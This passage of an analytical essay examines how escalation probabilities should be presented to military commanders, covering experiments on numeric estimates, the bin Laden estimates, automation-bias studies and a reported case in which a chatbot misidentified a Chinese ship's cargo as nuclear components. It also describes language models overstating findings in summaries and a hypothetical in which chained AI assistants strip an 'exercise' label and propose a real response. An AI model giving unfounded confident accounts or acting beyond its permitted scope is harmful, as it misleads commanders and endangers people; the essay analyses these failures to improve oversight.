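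Both sides had mostly argued from principle. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to test whether finer numbers are more accurate. Its findings help in deciding how far to round an estimate, but they don't show how readers react to one.

### Experiment one: officials reading estimates

In August 2015, Friedman and colleagues ran what they believed were the first direct tests of these claims about readers' reactions in national security. They recruited 407 officials on two advanced military education courses, 208 at the National War College and 199 at Air University. Most were American officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, a quarter were civilians from intelligence and other agencies, and the rest were foreign officers. They also surveyed 3,017 members of the American public online,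 split between two experiments.

In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. A random half saw every probability in words and the rest saw percentages. The researchers varied whether the odds were good, middling or poor. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information. The Air University group saw only the hostage rescue with middling odds.

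If numbers created an illusion of rigour, support should have risen. It didn't rise consistently in any scenario.

| Participants | Scenario | Change in support when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| National War College | All scenarios | −0.10 (no clear difference) |
| National War College | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 |
| Air University | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.81 |
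| Public | All scenarios | −0.45 |
| Public | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.98 |

Numbers also made participants more willing to wait. At Air University, support for delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

According to the study's summary, decision makers who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action. For officials, almost all the evidence for this comes from one scenario. Of the nine combinations of topic and odds tested at the National War College, only the hostage rescue with middling odds showed a clear drop in support. One clear result in nine could easily be luck, but the second group of officials showed the same drop. The study has broader evidence that numbers don't increase support than that they generally reduce it.

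Friedman and colleagues also tested a subtler version of the illusion, in which numbers make good odds look better and bad odds look worse. The results didn't fit this version either, because support fell most when the odds were middling.

It is unclear why numbers made people cautious, but arithmetic may be part of the explanation. In the middling hostage scenario, there was a 65% chance that the hostages were in the compound and, if they were, an 80% chance of getting them out alive. Multiplying the two gives a 52% chance of success. A reader who sees only "likely" and "very likely" can't do that multiplication and may be more hopeful as a result.

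The researchers' translation of words into numbers may also have contributed. They turned "unlikely" into 35% for the chance of harming civilians, but people ordinarily take the word to mean about 16%. Using the ordinary meanings of all the words, the verbal version described a rescue with about a 59% chance of success and a 16% chance of harming civilians, while the numerical version gave 52% and 35%. Participants saw a seven-word scale beside the verbal estimates, which may have reduced this difference. If the difference did matter, officials who saw the numbers were responding to a risk that the words had understated, rather than becoming timid because the estimates were numerical.

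The experiment is weaker evidence about the 73.4% panel. Both versions of the hostage scenario included a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, and a commander's screen may have no such warning. The probabilities were also all multiples of five, and all came from people. A reader might take "65%" from an analyst as a rough opinion and "73.4%" from software as a measurement. To test this, researchers would need to show officials the same estimate with and without the decimal place, attributed to a person in some versions and to a machine in others.

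### Experiment two: officials making estimates

The second experiment tested people who produce probabilities. The 208 National War College officials and 1,561 members of the public answered 35 questions. Thirty were about facts, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were about future events. Half the participants answered with percentages and half with one of seven terms, from "remote" to "almost certain".

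A percentage can carry more detail than a word, so the researchers had to make the two kinds of answer comparable. They sorted the percentages into the bands that matched the seven words, gave every answer in a band the same value, and then calculated Brier scores.

The officials who used numbers scored 14% worse than those who used words. Among the public, the gap was 11%. Under other scoring methods, the officials who used numbers still did worse, by between 6% and 17%. The cause was overconfidence. The officials' numerical answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for their verbal answers.

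A scale of words may keep people from giving extreme answers. Suppose an official feels sure of statements that are true only 80% of the time. Answering "100%" each time gives a Brier score of 0.20. If the strongest available answer is "almost certain", counted as 93%, the score improves slightly to 0.18, even though the official knows no more than before. Friedman and colleagues accept that the effect may come from the answer scale rather than a different way of thinking.

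The weakest performers accounted for most of the harm from using numbers. Leaving out the worst-scoring quarter of the officials reduced the gap between words and numbers to 5%, and the better half showed no clear difference. Professional analysts might therefore lose little by using numbers. The study cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who checked a large set of real intelligence estimates and found them underconfident overall.

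In Friedman's later survey of 1,894 officials, they were about as overconfident with words as with numbers, and two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Training officers to use numbers is probably better than taking the numbers away.

Neither experiment tested the claim about blame. Friedman and colleagues considered that fear of criticism might make analysts hedge when they had to give a number, and found the opposite, but the participants' careers didn't depend on their survey answers. An analyst whose forecast will go into a permanent record might still move every estimate closer to 50%.

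### The bin Laden estimates

The search for Osama bin Laden shows that numbers can confuse a decision maker too. The CIA had followed a man it believed was his former courier to a compound in Abbottabad. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that the question of whether bin Laden lived there came up in roughly 40 intelligence reviews and several meetings with President Obama. At one meeting in March 2011, Obama heard the two estimates described earlier, 95% from the leader of the CIA's bin Laden team and 60% from Michael Morell. Most people there seemed to favour about 80%. A "Red Team" assigned to argue against the evidence gave the lowest estimate, 30% or 40% depending on the account.

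Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". Robert Gates, then defence secretary, remembered him calling it "a 50/50 crapshoot", according to the Miller Center's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*. The Washington Times reported that Obama described it on television a week after the raid as "a 55/45 situation".

Both figures are well below 69%, the average of his advisers' estimates of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40%. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the Red Team's 40% should have counted for less, because the team had orders to be sceptical. Leaving it out raises the average to 78%. They suggest that Obama may have leaned towards caution, or fallen back on 50/50 as people often do when a question seems too complicated.

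Caution is reasonable when a failed raid could kill soldiers and damage relations with Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that this caution belongs in the judgement of how bad failure would be, not in the probability. An analyst who adjusted probabilities out of caution would lower the estimated chance that bin Laden was in the compound but raise the estimated chance of a terrorist attack. Readers could not tell how much of either estimate came from evidence and how much from caution.

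One defense of averaging probability estimates uses an imaginary lottery. One urn holds 40% red marbles and another holds 80%. If you pick an urn at random, your chance of drawing red is 60%. By the same reasoning, two equally credible estimates of 40% and 80% should be treated as 60%, and if the higher one is twice as credible, as 67%. The arithmetic is sound, but someone still has to justify the weights, just as someone has to justify the choice of reference class.

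Averaging also assumes that the advisers have seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both start from a 5% chance of war. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that each analyst would presumably go higher after hearing what the other knew. If the two clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84%. Software that averaged the two estimates would therefore rate war as unlikely when the combined evidence makes it probable.

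That problem probably didn't arise over Abbottabad. Morell said the advisers were all looking at the same intelligence and differed because of their past experience.

The spread of figures also mixed likelihood with confidence. Obama couldn't tell whether 60% meant that the evidence was evenly balanced or that Morell distrusted it. Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given him one probability and one statement of responsiveness, their term for how far the probability might move if analysts gathered more information. An adviser might have said, "About 70%, and another month of watching is unlikely to change that by more than five points." The probability helps a president decide whether the odds justify a raid, and the statement of responsiveness helps him decide whether to wait.

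Obama ordered the raid anyway, so the confusion may not have affected the outcome. It would have if he had required a probability above, say, 60% to order the raid.

### An imagined 63.7%

A 2026 commentary imagines the Abbottabad meeting with an AI adviser that combines the other advisers' views into a 63.7% probability that bin Laden is in the compound. An unsigned Head Topics summary, *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, describes the example but doesn't name its author. The example very probably comes from *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026), an opinion article that TIME published on 8 November and that makes the same argument. Keren Yarhi-Milo warns that AI could give leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis".

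According to Head Topics, the author objects that 63.7% looks more precise but hides the advisers' disagreement, their competing assumptions and how they weighed the risks of acting and not acting. The objection to the precision is right. With the real estimates, the average is 66% if the Red Team said 30%, 69% if it said 40% and 78% if it is left out. Even the first digit depends on whether the system includes the Red Team, so the decimal place is meaningless.

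Obama heard the disagreement in full and concluded that the odds were 50-50, which matched almost none of the advice. A combined figure of "about 70%" would have served him better, provided he could also see that the team leader said 95%, that Morell said 60%, and why. Yarhi-Milo's imagined system does harm by giving a combined figure without the individual estimates and the reasons for them, and a human aide who told the president only "64%" would do the same harm.

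The commentary predicts that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services will rely on the same underlying AI models, built from overlapping data. Five agencies might then report figures close to 64%, and a president could take their agreement as confirmation even though the figures came from the same model. Before the Abbottabad raid, by contrast, the gap between estimates of 60% and 95% prompted Obama to ask why they differed.

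The 63.7% figure comes from a thought experiment, and neither of the 2017 experiments tested whether a single figure makes officials overlook disagreement. The nearest evidence is Friedman and Zeckhauser's survey of 223 national security professionals, described earlier, in which disagreement among analysts changed how respondents judged a decision. A direct test would give one group of officers the combined figure and another the separate estimates with reasons, then compare how many would order the raid or ask to wait.

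## Why do confident machine outputs go unchallenged?

A confident machine output often goes unchallenged because it looks like work that someone has already checked. In an experiment, few military cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI system's advice when they could check the answer themselves, but a commander usually can't check an escalation estimate that way. A confidence score may make the commander doubt the estimate, but it doesn't provide a better one.

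### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept it, with aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board. Officials then looked at the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the ship continued its voyage.

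*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, citing four unnamed sources. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command received intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate.

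CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may matter little. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that the Pentagon promoted its GenAI.mil platform for research and for formatting documents. The analyst used AI for both tasks, but nobody has shown that the analyst used GenAI.mil.

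TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is also unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake, and what checks the report had passed. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that CNN's account doesn't explain how officials eventually found the error. The system worked, though very late, if a routine check caught it, but if officials found it only because one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through.

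The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. According to The Maritime Executive, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but would have led to a wider conflict only in the wrong circumstances. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN's requests for comment.

### Where someone could have recorded a doubt

The finding passed through several steps on its way to the commanders, and someone could have attached a warning at each of them.

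| Step | Doubt that someone could have recorded |
|---|---|
| The analyst received intelligence about the manifest | How reliable the manifest was, and how exactly it described the cargo |
| The chatbot identified the cargo | Which harmless materials also fitted the description |
| The analyst accepted the answer | Whether a specialist in nuclear components had looked at it |
| AI turned the finding into a standard report | That AI had identified the cargo as well as formatting the report |
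| Commanders planned the boarding | Whether any evidence supported the claim apart from the chatbot's answer |

No public account shows whether the report contained any of these warnings, or any rating of likelihood or confidence. Officials apparently learned of AI's role only when they re-examined the report, so the fourth warning was probably missing or easy to overlook.

A commander who read "a chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest, and no specialist has checked the identification" would have known what was doubtful and whom to call. A general "AI-assisted" label would have been a weak substitute, because it would apply equally to a report in which AI had only formatted the headings, and it would soon appear on almost every report as more analysts used AI.

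A confidence rating might not have helped either, because analysts can't express doubt about an error they haven't noticed. This analyst might sincerely have written "high confidence" and made the report more persuasive.

Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. Veteran intelligence officials also said that AI increases the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. Shen Yi of Fudan University argues that the speed that attracts militaries to AI creates risks when they put it ahead of verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published by China's state-run Global Times).

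### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, or errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The ship report fits the description of an error of commission, while the staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike fit that of an error of omission. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

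Keating calls the ship case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but one error that the analyst accepted can't show that they relied on the chatbot too much. Whether they did depends on how often the chatbot was right, what else they could have consulted, and how much time they had.

Skipping checks can be reasonable for routine work. Suppose a chatbot identifies cargo correctly 98 times out of 100, and checking each answer takes half an hour. An analyst who checks every answer spends 25 hours for each mistake found. That may be too long for ordinary cargo, but it is easily justified when a mistake could lead a commander to send armed troops onto a Chinese ship. The analyst should therefore decide what to check based on the consequences of an error as well as its likelihood.

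More accurate tools can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool makes 10 errors in 100 answers and its users catch eight, so two get through. A better version makes only two errors, but its users have stopped checking and catch neither, so two still get through.

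### The aircraft experiments

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both tendencies in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and Sweden. Participants compared an aircraft's wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

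After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave advice, and participants could keep or change their answers. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong. They described the adviser as either extensively tested for the task (the high-confidence condition) or still being tested (the low-confidence condition).

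People changed their answers more often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to a wrong answer that the AI had suggested. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the correct answer from the guide.

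| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated rate when the AI's advice was wrong | 8.3% (range 4.4% to 12.1%) | 18.2% (range 15.0% to 21.3%) |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may be the reason, though they acknowledge that the study can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were both more worried about its dangers and more excited by it.

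Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's, so switching doesn't necessarily show excessive trust. The estimates in the last row adjust for practice scores and still differ clearly, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and much of the world has since become used to chatbots.

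The study's figures for algorithm aversion are much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups. But the 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, or 1,180 in total. About 44% of all their rounds included AI advice, so about 519 of the easier ones should have, which is almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. If so, cadets who kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it would have been counted as rejecting correct advice. The 44.4% would then not measure aversion, and the study wouldn't show whether cadets distrust good advice as much as other people do.

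### From identifying aircraft to judging escalation

The analyst who asked about the ship's cargo had a task somewhat like the one in the experiment. The ship was carrying particular goods, and a specialist might have identified them from the manifest or asked for more information. A commander who reads that an adversary has a 73.4% chance of escalating has no guide to check that figure against, because the outcome isn't settled yet and may depend on what the commander does next.

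In the harder rounds of the experiment, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants couldn't always work out the answer. This made those rounds closer to an escalation judgement. Kahn and colleagues reasonably left them out of their measure of automation bias, because someone who can't check advice may be right to follow it. But the exclusion means that the cadets' 8.3% is weak evidence of how often officers would accept a wrong estimate they couldn't check.

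Officers might do better than the cadets in some ways, because they usually have more than ten seconds and can question colleagues and ask for other sources. But the advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, and if Lyell and Coiera's finding also applies to escalation tools, officers would be more likely to accept a wrong estimate from a tool that had been right for months. The survey didn't test errors of omission, so it can't show whether cadets would notice an attack that the software had failed to report.

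The results also don't contradict the officials who worry about younger analysts, because the study compared young cadets with young civilians and didn't compare either group with experienced intelligence officers.

### What a confidence label changes

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing tests. The public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. The description of the testing affected cadets much more than whether the adviser was human or AI.

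Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested tool more is sensible in real work, but it couldn't improve the cadets' accuracy in the experiment, because the advisers labeled as well tested were as likely to be wrong as the others.

A confidence score for each answer could be more useful, since it can show which answers to doubt. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores relied on it more when the score was high and less when it was low, but their decisions didn't become more accurate. The researchers explained that people also need knowledge the AI lacks to correct its errors.

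Suppose a tool gives 80 answers with high confidence, of which 72 are right, and 20 with low confidence, of which 10 are right. Because of these scores, an officer ignores the tool's answers in the 20 low-confidence cases.

| How well the officer judges the 20 doubtful cases | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No better than the tool (10 right) | 82 |
| Better than the tool (14 right) | 86 |
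| Worse than the tool (7 right) | 79 |

The officer trusts the tool at the right times in all three cases but makes better decisions in only one. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were in the last of these cases when they overruled a language model. A low score may still help an officer who can wait or ask someone else, which the participants couldn't do.

The confidence score also has to be accurate. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Jingshu Li and colleagues, 2024) found that people had trouble noticing when an AI's confidence was too high or too low. When told about the miscalibration, people did notice it, but they then relied on the AI too little, and their decisions didn't improve. Warning a command staff that a tool is "often overconfident" may have the same effect, unless the warning also identifies the cases in which the tool is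 still worth following.

More explanation doesn't reliably prevent misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or hard to follow. The most effective designs encouraged people to question the output and verify it independently. In the ship case, such a design might have required the analyst to identify the cargo before seeing the chatbot's answer, or to find one source the chatbot hadn't used.

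### Patriot, Aegis and the rules people follow

Even a sceptical operator works within the habits and rules of an organisation. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), published by Georgetown's CSET, Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compare the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air-defence systems. Both can track and fire at incoming threats with little human involvement, but the two services have trained and supervised their operators differently.

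During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned in training to trust its software. Navy crews have generally kept closer control of Aegis and adjusted its automatic functions to the situation.

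The comparison supports the case for training and doctrine, but the systems also differ in other ways. A Patriot battery may have very little time to stop a ballistic missile, and the batteries in Iraq often had poor contact with other units. A warship has a larger crew and more sensors. Two friendly-fire incidents in one war can't show how much of the difference came from doctrine.

In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. But the Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Some of the crew may therefore have misread or misheard the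 information instead of distrusting it. In either case, telling officers to be more sceptical of machines would not have prevented the shootdown.

Commanders can also decide to accept a tool's errors. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in the early Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that was used to identify Hamas members and was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the commanders' policy was mainly at fault, and training operators to resist automation bias would have prevented few of the errors.

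Someone has to decide how high an escalation estimate must be before a headquarters acts on it. If the rule is to move ships whenever the estimate passes 70%, the officer on duty may follow it perfectly and still act on a bad estimate. The person who set the 70% threshold should have to justify it.

Checking machine outputs requires people with the right skills. Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. But he also described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said he could barely find people for the work as early as 2017.

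### How caveats disappear

Human analysts also leave out uncertainty. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a crisis-simulation programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, began her career as an Air Force intelligence officer. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she told Keating. She said a bad officer doesn't tell colleagues how uncertain the data is, or even question where it came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident and harder to see the sources.

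Her comment is based on experience rather than measurement, but it suggests that a fairer test would compare an AI summary with one written by a busy officer, not with a perfect one.

Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee made a similar comparison for science in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). They checked whether 4,900 summaries from ten language models claimed more than the original texts. A typical overstatement turns "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective". ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts, and asking the models to be accurate didn't solve the problem.

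Those models are now old, and a scientific paper isn't an intelligence report, but the same kind of change would be dangerous in a crisis. "Two sources reported vehicles leaving the barracks on Tuesday" could become "the brigade is deploying". The second sentence is shorter and easier to brief, but it leaves out the number of sources, the date and the possibility that the vehicles left for another reason.

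A caveat is more likely to be lost each time an assessment is summarized. An analyst's assessment might easily go through three summaries before it reaches a commander, one for the daily report, one for the planners and one for the briefing slide. If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping a particular caveat, the caveat has only a 51% chance of reaching the commander.

Details changed quickly in press coverage of the Chinese ship, and a reader who saw only one version couldn't tell which ones had changed. The reported "components of a nuclear weapons program" became "nuclear arms on board" in TechRadar's headline. The plan to board the ship became an attack in Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. The summary line of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while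 other outlets attribute it to the chatbot. Ynetnews reports that a single source said the error wasn't an isolated case, while The Maritime Executive attributes the claim to "CNN's sources".

### When one source looks like several

The accounts in all nine newspapers and websites go back to CNN and its four sources, so the later articles add almost no evidence to the first. A reader who found the story in all nine might think that nine newsrooms had separately established the facts.

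An example shows the size of this mistake. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 5% chance that an adversary is preparing an attack, then receives a report of preparations. Such a report is eight times as likely if the preparations are real as if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, it raises the chance to 30%. Three independent reports of the same quality would raise it to 96%. But if all three come from the same original source and none adds new evidence, the chance should stay at 30%.

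AI makes it easier to produce several reports from a single source. *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, an October 2026 analysis in Eurasia Review, gives a hypothetical example in which staff invent a missile strike for a military exercise. One AI assistant summarises it, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The "exercise" label is lost in the process, and an officer sees three consistent documents about an event that never happened. When a test scenario reached live screens at NORAD in 1979, officers could compare it with the sensors, but an officer who receives three polished documents may not know that there is anything to compare them with.

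The analysis doesn't claim this has happened. It mentions an AI planning experiment by the US Army's III Armored Corps and a large NATO exercise, but no such breach was reported in either. It argues that human approval can't correct a false premise that nobody has checked, and that writing "exercise only" in a prompt won't stop an AI agent with access to live systems. The receiving systems would need to enforce the restriction themselves.

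The commentary summarised by Head Topics uses "synthetic consensus" to mean the false agreement that can arise when agencies share AI models. It proposes that AI systems challenge decision-makers by giving the strongest competing explanations and separating facts from inferences. In the ship example, a chatbot could have listed ordinary goods that matched the manifest. Asking the same model to criticise its own answer would still be a weaker check than asking someone with other evidence, because the model might repeat its original mistake.

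Eurasia Review proposes testing whether the record of where data came from is preserved. Exercise directors would deliberately remove a label, resend an old briefing, insert contradictory reports or send a simulated order towards a protected live system. They would then record what the system blocked, what reached a person, and how long it took to regain control. Exercise data would keep its label through every summary and export, and training software would have expiring permissions that don't allow it to issue real orders.

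One objection is that so many controls would make exercises slow and artificial. Eurasia Review replies that the invented enemy can be as convincing as the directors like, as long as nothing it does can authorise action outside the exercise. The same tests would also work for ordinary intelligence work. A staff could put a harmless false identification into a training copy of its reporting system, let the usual AI tools summarise it, and see whether anyone asks for the identification's source before the simulated aircraft take off.

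## How precise should an escalation estimate be, and how should it be displayed?

Rounding an escalation estimate to the nearest five or ten percentage points usually makes it almost no less accurate. Replacing it with a broad word such as "likely" loses more accuracy, especially when the right decision depends on where the figure falls within the range that word covers. If the panel's 73.4% is based on eleven past crises, the panel should display "about 70%", with a range and a few lines on what the figure refers to and where it comes from.

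### What rounding costs

Suppose the true probability of an attack is p and the staff reports q. With probability p the attack comes and the forecast scores (1 − q)²; otherwise it scores q². The expected Brier score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term, p(1 − p), comes from chance, so it remains even if a forecaster knows p exactly. The second term is the added error from reporting q instead of p. If p is 73%, the first term is 0.197 and the second depends on q.

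| Reported figure | Added to the expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0004 |
| 70% | 0.0009 |
| 67.5%, the midpoint of the American band for "likely" | 0.0030 |
| 50% | 0.0529 |

Reporting 75% makes the expected score 0.2% worse, and using the midpoint of "likely" makes it 1.5% worse.

A real estimate also has some unknown error before anyone rounds it. If the typical error is s, it adds s² to the expected score. Rounding to steps of width w adds about w²/12 on average, so steps as wide as the typical error increase the penalty by only a twelfth. If 8 of 11 similar crises ended in an attack, sampling error alone is typically about 13 percentage points, so rounding to the nearest ten is precise enough. For 6 of 40 crises, the typical error is about 6 points, which justifies rounding to the nearest five.

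Small probabilities need different treatment. Reporting a 0.1% chance of nuclear use as 1% adds less than 0.0001 to the expected Brier score but makes the expected loss look ten times larger. Near zero, a staff should therefore preserve the ratio between such estimates by writing "about 1 in 1,000" or "about 1 in 100", provided it has enough evidence to distinguish the two, which it usually doesn't for nuclear use.

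### What the forecasting tournament showed

The formula gives the loss of accuracy from rounding a correct probability. Friedman and colleagues tested whether the fine detail in real forecasts is worth keeping, using the 888,328 forecasts mentioned earlier. The Good Judgment Project, a team in the ACE tournament, had collected them from 1,832 people between 2011 and 2015. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a band and measured how much worse the Brier scores became across 380 questions.

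| Bands used | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bands of Directive 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, as with low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, as with "we judge" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages look very large partly because their original scores were low. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal bands, raises the score to about 0.005, roughly fifty times worse but still excellent. With seven equal bands, the superforecasters' median loss was 10.2%.

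Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal bands into which forecasts could be rounded without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. It averaged about 6 per question for the whole group and about 11 for each superforecaster. With 11 bands, each is about nine percentage points wide. The method was deliberately conservative, so finer detail may have carried some information, but a panel that shows tenths of a percentage point has 1,001 possible values, far more than 11.

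The result may carry over to rare escalation, but this is uncertain. The questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb, and the benefits of precision didn't depend on region or topic. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains in accuracy were especially large for very rare events.

The gains from precision depended on who was forecasting. When superforecasters gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, rounding to seven equal bands made their scores 86% worse on average. For the group as a whole, rounding such forecasts improved the median score by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more severely. For example, rounding a forecast of 1% to 7% helps when the true probability is nearer 8%.

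A developer therefore has to find out which group a tool resembles. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a forum post, examines when a forecaster's extra digits become noise, using the example of a man who forecasts a North Korean missile test at 24.566%. One way to check a tool is to round its past forecasts more and more coarsely until its score gets clearly worse. But this takes a long record. Even if a tool's unrounded forecasts near 73% were exactly right, it would need about 3,600 resolved cases for a 50% chance of showing that ten-point steps were too coarse. No tool has that many attacks between states to learn from, so coarse steps should be the default.

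### When precision can change the decision

A more precise estimate matters to a commander when it could change the decision to act. In the port example, the threshold for acting was the cost of moving the ships, 1 unit, divided by the loss this would prevent. The 40 similar crises gave a range of 7% to 29%. If moving the ships prevents a loss of 2 units, the threshold is 50%, which is above the whole range, so the ships should stay and a more precise estimate would change nothing. If it prevents a loss of 5 units, the threshold is 20%, which is inside the range, so a more precise estimate could determine whether to move them.

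In the second case, more information may be worth waiting for. Suppose the staff estimate a 15% chance of attack, and a reconnaissance flight would show whether the standoff is dangerous, with a 29% chance, or calmer, with a 7% chance. Without the flight, the best choice is to leave the ships in port, with an expected loss of 0.75 units. With it, the staff would find the lower figure about 64% of the time and leave the ships in port, with an expected loss of 0.35. Otherwise they would move the ships, with a loss of 1. The average is 0.59, so the flight reduces the expected loss by about 0.16 units. The commander should wait if the flight and the delay together would add less than that to the loss. Otherwise, the commander should look for a step that is easy to reverse, such as keeping the ships ready to sail.

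At the 50% threshold the same flight saves nothing, because the ships stay whatever it finds.

The ends of the range aren't firm limits. A threshold of 31% is just above the range, but a slightly different choice of past crises could move the upper end past it. A staff should not assume that the risk falls below a threshold that close.

One estimate may also inform several decisions with different thresholds. "Likely" covers 55% to 80% on the American scale, so it is enough for a commander who would act at 40% but not for one who would act at 70%. The analyst often doesn't know which thresholds matter, which is a good reason to send a rounded number instead of a word.

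### How readers misread each format

Most experiments on display formats have used civilians or mock reports, so they only suggest how a command staff would react.

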